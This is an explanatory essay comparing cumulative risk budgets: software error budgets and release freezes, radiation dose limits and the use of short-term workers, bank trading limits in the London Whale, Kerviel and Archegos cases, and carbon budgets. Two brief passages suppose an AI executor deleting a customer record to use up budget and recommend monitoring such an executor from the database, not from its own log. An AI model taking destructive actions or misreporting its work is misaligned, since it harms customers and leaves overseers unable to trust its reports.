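| The service has overspent its budget for the past four weeks | The team halts all changes except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent faults, until the service meets its objective again |
| One incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget | The team reviews the incident in writing and sets at least one top-priority task to address the root cause |
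| One class of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget | The team puts a top-priority item in its plan for the next quarter |
| People disagree about the calculation or the response | The chief technology officer decides |

With a 99.9% objective, the four-week budget is about 40 minutes, so a total outage of just over eight minutes requires a review even if the rest of the budget is unspent. The monitoring company OpenObserve points out that without the exception for urgent fixes, people may treat an empty budget as a reason to stop everything, including the repair.

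During a freeze, what developers work on depends on what used up the budget. They must work on reliability if the cause was their own bug or mistake, or if a review finds a way to make the game less dependent on some other service. They may continue with new features if the cause was a company-wide network failure, load tests, errors that affected no users, or another team's service when that team has already frozen its own releases. As written, these exceptions do not lift the freeze on releases, so a team can be kept from releasing through somebody else's fault. Google defends this on the grounds that everyone shares responsibility for keeping the service up. Thurgood also states that the policy is not a punishment.

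The freeze in this policy is all or nothing. Engineers call that "bang-bang" control, and Google considers it cruder than slowing releases as the budget runs low. A template on the blog youngju.dev (2026) does this in stages:

| Budget left | Releases |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | Normal, and engineers may cause faults on purpose as a test |
| 20–50% | At most two a week |
| Less than 20% | Only changes that improve reliability |
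| None | Everything non-essential stops |

Stages like these don't take the date into account, although having 45% of a calendar month's budget left is alarming on the 3rd but not on the 28th. The thresholds also have to fit the service's ordinary error rate. Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, test a policy on an imaginary 99.9% service that loses half its budget to background errors. With a rolling budget, such a service would never have more than 50% left, so under the template it could never release at the normal rate.

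### Rolling and calendar windows

A calendar window refills the budget on a fixed date, such as the first of the month. A rolling window covers the most recent days, so each error stops counting once it falls outside the window. With a calendar window, an outage that uses the whole budget on 2 June leads to a four-week freeze, while the same outage on 29 June leads to a freeze of two days. With a 30-day rolling window, the freeze lasts about 30 days in both cases.

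An error budget that resets on calendar dates lets a service use one full budget on 30 June and another on 1 July. Google points out that users who suffer an outage on the last day of a month still remember it on the first day of the next. A team with budget left on 30 June also has a reason to take risks before the budget expires. But calendar windows fit business planning, so Google uses quarterly summaries for projects alongside a rolling window of four weeks. It prefers four weeks to 30 days because every four-week window contains the same number of weekends.

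Rolling windows also have a drawback, because the budget spent on one large outage returns all at once when the outage drops out of the window, whether or not anyone has fixed the cause. Google Cloud (2018) recommends waiting until about 20% of the budget has built up again before ending the freeze, so that a minor fault does not immediately restart it. It concedes that a month-long freeze "may not be acceptable", and recommends that the team then at least slow its releases drastically and use the time to fix the causes.

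### Taking Chubby down on purpose

Chubby is a service that lets programs on many machines agree on which of them may use a shared resource, and it also stores small amounts of data. Burrows (2006) explains in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* that its designers put availability ahead of speed. They succeeded so well that other teams at Google began to build services that could not work without it. When the global version of Chubby failed, those services failed too, often in ways users noticed.

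Google's engineers responded by making Chubby less reliable. If no real failure has brought it below its target in a quarter, they shut it down for a while on purpose. Teams that depend on it too heavily find out soon, during an outage the engineers can control.

In *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my*, Ross and Rensin (2017) describe a similar exercise with servers that Google had intended only for testing. The support team was allowed to leave the servers down for 48 hours, but experimental services that relied on them gradually became critical, and an outage of a few hours caused alarm. The owners now give a warning and then block nearly all use of the servers for several hours each quarter, lifting the block if it causes a major problem. They then help the teams that were misusing the servers to move elsewhere.

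When budget goes unspent, developers have also missed chances to release features and save money. Google therefore treats an availability target as both a minimum and a maximum, and aims to exceed it only slightly. *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a service that earns $1 million. Raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would add at most 0.09% to its revenue, or $900, while each such improvement may cost 100 times as much as the one before. Users might not notice the improvement, because their own phones and internet connections fail more often.

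Both arguments assume that people can fix the failures. Engineers can switch Chubby back on, but a company would gain nothing if an executor deleted a customer's record to use up leftover deviation budget.

### Rare disasters, poor indicators and waived freezes

Counting errors can understate the harm from a rare, severe failure. Google gives an example with a four-week budget of 109,897 errors. A faulty release causes 14,066 errors, or 13% of the budget, and a 20-hour database failure causes 72,000, or 65%. The company has two or three bad releases a year but only one database failure in five years, so on average the releases cause at least twice as many errors. Google concludes that the company should improve its releases first. That follows if every error does equal harm, but 20 hours without service may drive away customers who would have tolerated several shorter outages. *Embracing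 Risk* acknowledges that a constant low rate of errors and a full outage can affect a business very differently even when the total number of errors is the same.

The kind of error also matters. An address book that fails to show some profile pictures is a nuisance, but one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger may destroy trust in the service. Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers investigate the second kind of error. They would then be deliberately using up their error budget to stop a harm that the budget does not measure.

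Some large outages happen without any component failing. In one such outage in 2019, most people who searched Google Maps for places in Japan could not find them for a day. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce the safety engineering methods that Google is adopting to anticipate such outages. An error budget can show how much of it an outage used, but past spending gives little warning of a new kind of failure.

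Even for ordinary failures, the indicator may not match what users experience. Google suggests comparing the budget lost each day with the number of support tickets. In its example the two usually rise together, but on one day 40 tickets arrived although the service lost none of its budget, and on another only five arrived although it lost 10%. Teams can correct a mismatch by adjusting the objective or by measuring closer to the user, for instance in the browser instead of on the server.

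Deciding which errors to count can also require judgement. Ross and Rensin describe a service that rejects requests above a customer's daily quota. In one case, a customer's faulty app sends far too many requests and the service correctly rejects two million of them. In another, the operators accidentally install an empty quota file and the service wrongly rejects 1.5 million requests. Both cases produce the same error message, so if the operators exclude it from the count to avoid blame for the customer's mistake, they also leave out the errors they caused themselves.

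Keeping to a freeze is perhaps the hardest part. TechBeacon's *SRE in practice* notes that teams can use error budgets without SREs, provided they have the discipline to stop releasing new features once they breach the objective. Readers cannot tell from a published policy how often a team waives it. If the people involved cannot agree to apply the policy, Google sends them back to the approval stage, where they may revise the indicator or the objective until everyone accepts the consequences. Google also recommends a looser objective for a service that misses its target while its customers remain happy. That is sensible if the target was too strict, but the question comes up just when the developers have a release waiting.

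## Choosing whose account is charged: radiation dose and temporary workers

Radiation limits apply to individual workers, so a nuclear plant can hire more people for a high-dose job, each with an unused allowance. Plants in several countries have long done this with short-term staff. The practice can keep every worker within the limit without reducing the total dose. A software team cannot enlarge its error budget this way, because the budget belongs to the service.

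### Two limits and the assumption behind them

ICRP recommends that a worker's effective dose, the weighted sum over tissues, average at most 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year over five years, with at most 50 mSv in any one year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided against the lower international figure when it rewrote its rules in 1991, and the US limit is 50 mSv every year. Over five years, a worker can receive up to 100 mSv under ICRP's recommendation and up to 250 mSv under the US limit.

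The annual limits stand in for a lifetime limit. NRC explains that a lifetime's exposure is impractical to measure, so regulators in effect divide an acceptable lifetime total into yearly portions. This makes sense only if doses received years apart add up. Burns and similar injuries occur only above a threshold, and the body can heal between exposures. For cancer, regulators rely on the linear no-threshold assumption, under which the added risk is proportional to the dose, however small:

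added risk = k × dose

A smaller dose lowers the chance of cancer, not its severity. In one calculation, NRC uses a k of 5 × 10⁻⁴ per rem for fatal cancer. One rem is 10 mSv, so each millisievert adds 0.005 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer. Receiving 10 mSv this year and 30 mSv next year adds the same risk as receiving 40 mSv at once.

By the same arithmetic, the expected number of deaths in a group is k times the sum of everyone's doses. This sum is called the collective dose and is measured in person-millisieverts (person-mSv). Suppose a reactor repair will result in a collective dose of 1,000 person-mSv no matter how the plant staffs it.

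| Workers | Dose for each | Added risk for each | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 mSv | 0.25% | 0.05 |
| 100 | 10 mSv | 0.05% | 0.05 |
| 250 | 4 mSv | 0.02% | 0.05 |

Nobody exceeds 50 mSv in any of these cases, and each leads to an average of one death per 20 repairs. Many people would still think it fairer for 100 workers to bear a small risk than for 20 to bear one five times as large. But the individual limit gives the plant no reason to reduce the total of 1,000 person-mSv, and a larger crew may increase it. If every worker also receives 1 mSv on the way in and out, a crew of 20 adds 20 person-mSv and a crew of 100 adds 100.

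The number of workers needed also depends on how often the dose limit renews. If the plant needs the same repair every year, the US limit allows the same 20 people to do it each time. Under ICRP's recommendation, those workers would use up their five-year allowance in two years. Five annual repairs would involve a total dose of 5,000 person-mSv, so the plant would need at least 50 workers.

### Short-term workers in three countries

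Before 1991, US rules let workers carry over unused dose from their whole adult lives. The lifetime allowance was 50 mSv for each year past the age of 18, and a worker with a known dose history could receive up to 30 mSv in a quarter. A 38-year-old who had never worked with radiation had an unused allowance of 1,000 mSv, and a plant could use 30 mSv of it on a job lasting minutes. In 1974, Robert Gillette described in *Science* how a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at West Valley, New York, had relied on such "transient" workers, whom people in the industry called jumpers. The NRC reports that plants still sometimes "use additional workers to spread out the dose" during maintenance.

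In France, the sociologist Annie Thébaud-Mony found that employees of outside contractors received about 80% of the collective dose at the nuclear plants of EDF, the national electricity company. That share depends partly on how many people were in each group, so it does not by itself show that individual contractors received higher doses than EDF employees.

Figures from Japan separate the two. *Dying for TEPCO?* (Paul Jobin, 2011) gives official data for Fukushima Daiichi in the 2009 fiscal year, before the accident. TEPCO is the company that ran the plant.

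| Annual dose | TEPCO employees | Contract workers |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 mSv | 36 | 671 |
| 10–15 mSv | 2 | 220 |
| 15–20 mSv | 0 | 35 |
| Whole workforce | 1,108 | 9,195 |

About 10% of the contract workers received more than 5 mSv, against 3.4% of TEPCO's own staff. Above 10 mSv, the shares were 2.8% and 0.2%. The difference probably arose because contractors did most of the maintenance near radioactive equipment. None of these workers exceeded 20 mSv, so an inspector who checked only individual doses would have found nothing wrong.

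### Lead over the dosimeters

In December 2011, nine months after the accident that led Japan to raise its dose limit for emergency work, an executive at a subcontractor called Build-Up told workers at Fukushima Daiichi to cover their dosimeters with lead plates. The *Asahi Shimbun* newspaper reported this in July 2012. Some workers complied. The lead lowered the dosimeter readings without protecting the rest of the body.

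The executive argued that anyone who reached 50 mSv would have to stop working at nuclear plants. When a worker reached the limit, TEPCO only had to replace him, but he lost his income and the subcontractor lost a trained employee. The exhaustion rule thus gave both the worker it was meant to protect and his employer a reason to falsify the dose record. TEPCO later introduced protective suits with a transparent chest panel so that others could see the dosimeter.

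### Registers, passbooks and shared targets

A worker who receives 15 mSv at each of four plants has received 60 mSv in total, though each plant may have a record of only its own 15. National dose registers and passbooks track the worker's total across plants. Japan has had a central register since 1977, and its nuclear workers carry a passbook from plant to plant. A European directive of 1990 required a similar individual record for outside workers, and France has a national database.

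These records can show that one person has received too much, but they do not count against a plant that spreads a job over many people. They also include only doses that were measured, and US rules require individual monitoring only for workers likely to exceed 5 mSv, which is 10% of the limit. If the plant gives its repair to 250 people at 4 mSv each, it may not have to measure any of their doses, even though they total 1,000 person-mSv.

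French labour law sets the dose limit for a short contract in proportion to its length. With an annual limit of 20 mSv, a three-month contract allows 5 mSv. If a worker on a fixed-term contract has received 10 mSv by the time it ends, the employer must offer to extend the contract to six months. This makes it more expensive to hire someone for a few days and use up a year's allowance. But the employer can still divide the job among more people so that each stays within a smaller share.

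A target for collective dose removes the advantage of dividing the job among more workers. If a plant sets a target of 800 person-mSv for the repair, it has to cut 200 person-mSv through shielding, robots or faster work. It also needs an individual limit, because the crew with the lower collective dose can have higher individual doses. Suppose ten specialists could do another job at 40 mSv each, while 50 less experienced workers would take longer and receive 12 mSv each. The specialists' collective dose would be lower, at 400 person-mSv compared with 600, but under ICRP's recommendation they could not do the job every year. A plant can also meet its collective target by postponing maintenance, which may create a different danger.

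The broadest remedy is the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The International Atomic Energy Agency's definition, which the NRC quotes, covers the size of individual doses, the likelihood of exposure and the number of people exposed. A plant that adds 80 people to a crew therefore has to justify exposing them, even if everyone's dose is within the limit.

How much it is reasonable to spend on reducing dose depends on the dollar value assigned to avoiding it. The NRC uses $5,200 per person-rem, in 2014 dollars, which it calculates from the value society places on small reductions in the risk of death. The repair exposes workers to a total of 100 person-rem, so avoiding the whole dose would be worth up to $520,000, and a robot that avoided 40% of it would be worth up to $208,000. Spreading the same dose over 100 workers instead of 20 is worth nothing by this measure.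 US plants set their own benchmarks, which vary widely and are generally far above $5,200.

### How well does the sum predict harm?

If the linear assumption is wrong, spreading a dose over more workers could change the expected harm. Suppose the first 10 mSv a person receives in a year did no damage, and only the excess counted. The expected number of deaths would then be zero in the crew of 100 and 0.04 in the crew of 20, so hiring more workers would reduce the total risk rather than just redistribute it. If small doses did more damage per millisievert than large ones, hiring more workers would increase the expected number of deaths.

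The linear assumption is difficult to test at low doses because any extra cancers are hard to detect. About 20% of Americans die of cancer, so about 20 people in the crew of 100 would die of it without the repair, and the linear assumption predicts 0.05 more deaths with it. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), David Brenner, a radiation researcher at Columbia University, describes this as looking for a very small increase over a very large background. Among atomic bomb survivors, cancer deaths rise in proportion to dose down to about 100 milligrays (100 mSv for gamma rays). Below that, chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect.

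Critics of the assumption emphasise this gap. According to Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025), researchers at Idaho National Laboratory concluded that studies had generally not found statistically significant harm below 100 mSv when people received the dose slowly. They also pointed to cells' ability to repair themselves. Because the linear prediction is for such a small effect, a result that is not significant may still be compatible with it. The Idaho researchers still recommended keeping the current annual limit of 50 mSv for workers, but proposed raising the limit for the public from 1 to 5 mSv.

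Hargraves goes further in *Strength of Association*, a newsletter that advocates looser rules. He argues that the rate of exposure matters but the accumulated total hardly does. He proposes a limit of 2 mSv a day, which would replace the cumulative budget with a per-step limit. Someone who received the maximum on 250 working days would receive 500 mSv in a year, ten times the present US limit.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the INWORKS study, in which Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023) followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. Deaths from solid cancers rose by about 5% for each 100 milligrays of accumulated dose. When the researchers looked only at doses below 100 milligrays, the estimated increase per milligray was about twice as large, though much less certain. These results support adding doses over a career and give no sign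 of a threshold near 100 mSv, but they can't rule out one at 5 or 10 mSv. The NRC cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv.

### The American review

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear assumption and ALARA. The agency's proposed rule, published on 15 July 2026, removes ALARA but keeps the linear assumption, on the grounds that no alternative has enough scientific support. It also leaves the standard annual dose limits unchanged. The public comment period ended on 31 August, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 17 February 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

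The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to telling motorists who already have a speed limit that they must also drive as slowly as is reasonably achievable. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told Texas Public Radio that ALARA had been a fair idea but that people disagree about what is reasonable. Its replacement is a "graded approach", in which a plant must take more precautions as expected doses pass fixed thresholds. Above 1 mSv a year it must train workers, and above 5 mSv it must monitor them, as it must already. These thresholds apply to individual doses, so a plant can stay below them by dividing the work among more people. Collective dose would still count mainly in the planned guidance, which would accept the price of $5,200 per person-rem as one way to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost.

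Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, warns that companies will lose an incentive to maintain practices that protect their workers. In WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026), Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, replies that plants will not let doses rise to the limits. Plants do have another reason to keep doses down, because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. The NRC notes that US workers rarely approach even small fractions of the limits, but it attributes this to precautions generally based on ALARA, so past doses are a poor guide to what would happen without it.

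The proposal would also let workers use allowance left over from earlier years. The formula starts with 250 mSv for five years and subtracts what the worker has received in the current year and the previous four. The plant could then authorise up to 100 mSv in total this year. Someone who had received 5 mSv in each of the previous four years would have 230 mSv left, so they could receive the full 100. Ten such people could do the 1,000 person-mSv repair, each with an added risk of 0.5%.

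Plants can already plan exposures of up to 100 mSv in a year under a procedure from 1991, but none has reported using it. The NRC thinks the paperwork, including the need to establish each worker's lifetime dose, probably discourages them. The new procedure would require only five years of records. The plant would have to approve the extra dose in writing beforehand and tell the worker about the risks, and it could not use the procedure for minors or women who have declared a pregnancy. Read literally, the formula gives the largest balance to a worker with no recorded dose, so a plant that needed a few people for a high-dose job would again have a reason to look for newcomers.

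## Limits on traders: how banks' risk budgets were breached and remeasured

A bank's directors decide how much it may lose, and risk managers divide that amount among divisions and trading desks. Every desk can stay within its limit while the bank as a whole risks more than the directors intended, just as a nuclear plant can keep every worker within the dose limit while the total dose grows.

### From the directors to the desk

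Suppose a bank's directors will accept a loss of up to €1 billion in a bad year. Risk managers, who are supposed to be independent of the traders, turn this "risk appetite" into a limit for each division, then for each desk and sometimes for each trader. A desk usually has several limits. One might cap its loss on an ordinary bad day, another its loss if interest rates rise slightly, and a third its loss in an imagined crash.

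Most of these limits cap the risk a desk carries at one moment. A desk that may risk €10 million a day can lose €10 million on Monday and start Tuesday with the same limit. A stop-loss limit is closer to a cumulative budget, because it adds up the desk's gains and losses over a week or a month. With a stop-loss of €30 million a month, three such losses in a month would require the desk to cut its positions, or at least explain the losses.

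The commonest measure of risk is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a desk should exceed only with some small probability. At 95% confidence, with L for the loss over a given period,

VaR = the smallest ℓ for which P(L > ℓ) ≤ 5%

A desk with a one-day VaR of €10 million should lose more than that on about one trading day in 20, but VaR does not measure how much more.

### Two safe loans that are risky together

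Because of this blind spot, adding up the VaRs of separate positions can understate their combined risk. A loan with a 4% chance of losing 100 and a 96% chance of losing nothing has a 95% VaR of zero, because the chance of any loss is below 5%. A second, independent loan on the same terms also has a VaR of zero. But the chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, so the two together have a VaR of 100.

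The gap widens with the number of desks. If 100 desks each hold one such loan, every desk reports a VaR of zero and so stays within any limit on its own VaR, but the bank should expect four failures and has a VaR of 700.

Expected shortfall repairs this by averaging the losses in the worst 5% of cases. For one loan, the worst 5% consists of the 4% in which it fails and another 1% in which nothing happens, so the average is (4 × 100 + 1 × 0)/5 = 80. For two loans, both fail 0.16% of the time, and exactly one fails in the remaining 4.84%:

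(0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100)/5 = 103.2

| Measure at 95% | One loan | Sum for two separate loans | Two loans together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Expected shortfall | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |

A bank's expected shortfall is never more than the sum of its desks' expected shortfalls, a property called subadditivity. This is because a desk's average loss on the bank's worst 5% of days can't exceed its average loss on its own worst 5%. Limits on each desk's expected shortfall therefore also limit the bank's, provided that the estimates are right.

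The bound can be very loose, like the worst-case rule for steel plates. The 100 desks' separate shortfalls sum to 8,000, but the bank's shortfall is about 853. Expected shortfall is also harder to check than VaR. A bank can test a VaR model by counting the days on which losses exceeded the estimate, but to test a shortfall model it needs to know the size of rare losses.

### Splitting the total between desks

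Because desks rarely all lose at once, banks often let desk limits add up to more than the bank-wide limit. Suppose one desk has a VaR of €60 million and another €80 million. If their results are independent and follow normal distributions centred on zero, their VaRs combine by root-sum-square to €100 million. The bank then has to decide how much of the €100 million to attribute to each desk.

The usual method takes its name from the mathematician Leonhard Euler. It applies to any measure of risk R that doubles when every position doubles. Each desk's contribution is the size of its position, w, times the rate at which the bank's total risk rises as that position grows:

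contribution of desk i = wᵢ × ∂R/∂wᵢ

By Euler's theorem, these contributions add up exactly to R. For the two desks they are 60²/100 = €36 million and 80²/100 = €64 million. If the measure is expected shortfall, a desk's contribution is its average loss in the bank's worst 5% of cases. A desk that tends to gain when the others lose has a negative contribution.

A desk's contribution to the bank's VaR can change even if the desk makes no trades. If the correlation between the two desks rises from zero to 0.5, the bank's VaR rises to €122 million, and the first desk's share rises from €36 million to €49 million. Correlations often rise in a crisis. With a correlation of 1, the total is €140 million, even though neither desk has changed its positions. A bank that sets desk limits on the assumption that losses will partly cancel therefore needs a separate limit on the total.

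The rule also fails if doubling a position more than doubles its risk. That happens when a bank owns so much of something that it can't sell without driving down the price, which is what went wrong at JPMorgan in 2012.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested the deposits that the bank had not lent out. Traders in London ran one of its portfolios, which held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The portfolio had begun as protection against a wave of defaults. At the end of 2011, managers wanted it to tie up less capital. Selling would have been expensive, so the traders added positions that were supposed to offset the old ones, and the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months. Rival traders called Bruno Iksil, the man behind the trades, the London Whale.

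*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes five kinds of limit on the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO). They capped value-at-risk (VaR), losses from a smaller and a larger move in credit prices, losses in a stress test, and accumulated losses, though the last limit was only advisory. The portfolio breached all five, and the investigators counted more than 330 breaches between 1 January and 30 April 2012. A breach counts again each day until it is fixed, so the total depends on how long the bank left breaches in place as well as how often traders caused new ones.

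The limits were also too broad. The bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that they covered the CIO as a whole, with none specific to the credit portfolio. The CIO's risk committee seldom met, some of its risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders, and its chief risk officer was new to the job.

In mid-January the portfolio pushed both the CIO and the entire bank over their VaR limits. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit from $125 million to $140 million, and the CIO's limit also rose temporarily. By the end of January, the CIO had a new VaR model.

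| Figure for the CIO | One-day VaR at 95% |
|---|---|
| Usual limit | $95 million |
| Temporary limit, January 2012 | $105 million |
| Old model, 27 January | $132 million |
| New model, same day | $66 million |
| First-quarter average, as published in April | $67 million |
| First-quarter average, recalculated with the old model in May | $129 million |

The new model put the same positions $29 million under the usual limit instead of $37 million over it. CIO staff had argued that the old model was too cautious, and they may have believed it. But they were working on its replacement while over the limit, and the bank's reviewers were under pressure to approve it quickly.

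The new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, with staff copying figures from one to the next by hand. An internal review had found this prone to error, but the bank never automated it. One formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of its old and new values, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, dividing the 1-point change by the average of 2.5 gives 40%, while dividing by the sum of 5 gives 20%. The task force thought this error had probably halved the volatility estimate and lowered the VaR. It did not establish how much of the VaR's fall from $132 million to $66 million came from the error and how much from the model's intended design.

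Another of the bank's models gave a much better warning in early March, when it estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a very bad year. A CIO risk manager wrote that such numbers looked like garbage.

The portfolio lost $719 million in the first quarter, then about $400 million on 10 April, roughly six times the VaR the bank published three days later. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), JPMorgan disclosed on 10 May that it had lost about $2 billion since the end of March. In the quarterly report it filed that day, it described its disclosure controls as effective. By the end of the year the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion.

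The recorded gains and losses were unreliable too. Traders had valued positions at the favourable end of the range of market prices, and the bank later cut its first-quarter revenue by $660 million to correct this. Any stop-loss based on the original figures would have triggered late. In January 2013, the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator required JPMorgan Chase to make changes, many of which the bank told investors its task force had recommended.

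### Positions missing from the ledger

JPMorgan's managers could see the breaches in 2012, but four years earlier Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader at the French bank Société Générale, had hidden his. His desk was supposed to profit from small price differences between similar securities, so a large purchase of one security should have been offset by a large sale of another. The entire desk's net position was limited to €125 million. By January 2008, Kerviel alone had bet about €50 billion, more than the bank's market value, that European share indices would rise.

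He hid this by entering fictitious trades in the opposite direction, which made his net position appear close to zero. He gave many of them a distant start date or a counterparty that would not need to confirm them soon, then cancelled them before anyone checked and entered new ones. He also used fictitious trades to conceal a profit of about €1.4 billion at the end of 2007, because a gain that large would have revealed the size of his bets. When the bank discovered the positions and sold them over three days in January, it lost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the earlier gain.

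A tighter limit would not have stopped him, since the recorded position was well inside the existing one. A limit on gross positions would have worked better, because a trader who buys €50 billion of futures and pretends to sell €50 billion has a net position of zero but a gross position of €100 billion. Cash deposits were another clue, since the exchange required them for the real trades but not for the fake ones. Similarly, an independent monitor of an AI executor would do better to read the executor's changes from the customer database than from the executor's own log.

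Société Générale's investigators found more than 70 alerts that staff had not followed up properly. Kerviel has always said that his superiors knew what he was doing and tolerated it while he made money. The courts convicted him, but in 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because of the bank's failings.

### Breaches that everyone could see

Archegos, a firm that managed the fortune of one investor, Bill Hwang, breached its risk limits at Credit Suisse without any bank employee having to falsify anything. It made large bets on a few companies through swaps, in which a bank passes on the gains and losses on shares in exchange for a fee and some collateral. If the shares fell and Archegos couldn't pay, the bank would bear the loss.

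In November 2019, Credit Suisse's annual review recommended more than doubling the risk limit for Archegos, although the firm's net assets had fallen by 40%. By April 2020, the bank's estimate of what it could lose if Archegos defaulted was more than ten times the new $20 million limit. Archegos also began to exceed its stress-test limits regularly. The bank had a contractual right to ask for more collateral, but it instead asked Archegos to add bets against the market as a whole. These would help in a general crash, and so improve the stress-test result, but they offered little protection if only the few companies that Archegos had bet on fell, as happened in March 2021.

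Collateral also shrank relative to the risk. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority explains that much of the portfolio had "static" margins, so its leverage changed over time. If Archegos put up $7.50 against $100 of shares and the price doubled, the $7.50 covered 3.75% of the shares' value instead of 7.5%. The bank also owed Archegos its gains when prices rose. According to BNN Bloomberg, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion shortly before the collapse.

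Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) lists seven Credit Suisse units and committees responsible for this kind of risk. Thomas Gottstein, the chief executive, said that a committee had discussed Archegos but had neither escalated the matter nor acted on the breaches. At one point the rules required another $3 billion of collateral. Fortune (2021) reports that the head of the unit in charge had staff request less than half of that, and Archegos ignored them. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion on a client that had brought in about $16 million of revenue in 2020.

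The law firm Paul, Weiss (2021), which investigated for the board, listed "large, persistent limit breaches" among the many warning signals. It blamed a business that put short-term profit first. The bank dismissed nine executives and took back about $70 million in pay.

| | Société Générale | Credit Suisse |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded position | Near zero | Far above the limit |
| Actual loss | €4.9 billion | $5.5 billion |
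| What was missing | An accurate ledger | An exhaustion rule that people enforced |

The two cases partly overlap, because Société Générale neglected warnings and part of the Archegos risk was hidden. Hwang's firm had made similar bets through several other banks, and each bank could see only its own share, much as a nuclear plant that records only on-site doses misses the radiation its workers receive elsewhere. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024, in part because Archegos had misled the banks about those other positions. Still, Credit Suisse's own figures were more than enough to justify acting a year before the default.

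### What regulators changed

The Volcker rule, which US regulators finished in December 2013, bars banks from most trading for their own profit. After the London Whale, regulators tightened the rule's exemption for hedges, requiring banks to show that a hedge reduced a specific, identifiable risk. They relaxed parts of that requirement in 2019.

The Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from the main financial centres, made a larger change to the rules on capital, the shareholders' money that a bank must have available to absorb losses. Its new standards for trading risk, published in 2016 and revised in 2019, replace VaR at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5%. The two are nearly equal for a normal distribution, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, so the switch matters mainly where extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution implies. The standards also allow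 up to 120 days for selling some positions, instead of ten days for all of them.

Banks need approval to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, and under the new standards each desk has to qualify separately. Its model must predict the frequency of large losses and the desk's actual gains and losses closely enough. A desk that fails has to use the regulators' standard formula, which usually requires more capital. These rules would make it harder to halve a desk's measured risk by changing the model, but each bank still sets its own internal limits and decides what happens when traders exceed them.

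Capital rules could not have made Credit Suisse enforce its limit on Archegos. In December 2024 the Basel Committee issued separate guidelines on dealing with clients like Archegos, covering what a bank should find out about them, how much collateral to demand and when to escalate a breach. These are only guidelines, and they rely on national supervisors to apply them.

Countries have been slow to adopt the trading standards. Canada, Japan and Switzerland already apply them. The European Union has twice postponed its version, most recently until January 2027, so that its banks would not face stricter rules than American competitors. Britain plans to start on the same date but delay the part covering banks' own models until 2028. American regulators proposed a version in 2023 and agreed to rewrite it the next year after heavy industry opposition. At the start of 2026, American banks were still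 calculating their trading capital from value at risk.

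## Carbon budgets: a total with no one able to stop the spending

A bank's managers can order a desk to sell its positions, though they sometimes fail to, but nobody has similar power over the world's CO₂ emissions. Scientists update their estimate every year of how much more CO₂ people can emit before the planet passes a given temperature, yet no government or agency has to stop when that budget runs out.

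### From a temperature to a tonnage

Because CO₂ lasts long in the air, a tonne emitted in 1970 adds about as much to today's warming as a tonne emitted in 2020. The warming from CO₂ therefore depends on total past emissions and very little on their timing. It rises almost linearly with that total because two effects roughly cancel. As CO₂ builds up, each extra tonne traps a little less heat, but more of it stays in the air because the oceans and plants absorb a smaller share.

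A budget for CO₂ can therefore use a plain sum, and it never refills. Methane is too short-lived to fit this pattern, so scientists subtract the warming they expect from other gases before they convert the rest into tonnes:

remaining budget = (limit − warming so far − future warming from other gases − delayed warming) / warming per tonne − feedbacks

Delayed warming is any warming that past CO₂ emissions have yet to cause, and the central estimate for it is zero. Feedbacks are effects that the other terms leave out, such as CO₂ from thawing permafrost. The best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO₂ causes 0.45°C of warming. If 0.2°C of allowable warming remains after the subtractions, the budget is 0.2/0.45 × 1,000, or about 440 billion tonnes before accounting for feedbacks.

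The remaining budget for a 1.5°C limit is smaller. Human activity had warmed the planet by an average of 1.24°C over 2016–2025, and other gases will probably add 0.10°C. That leaves 0.16°C, or about 360 billion tonnes of CO2, counting from the middle of that period. People emitted 213 billion tonnes between then and the end of 2025, and feedbacks reduce the budget by another 7 billion, which leaves about 140 billion tonnes. The published figure is 130 billion, presumably because these inputs are rounded.

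### How much is left

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the yearly report of an international research group, puts the remaining budget for limiting warming to 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes of CO2. It projects total emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, and at that rate the budget would last about three and a half years. Fossil fuel emissions will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, partly because the Iran conflict has reduced oil use, but peat fires and forest damage in South-East Asia are likely to push total emissions to a record.

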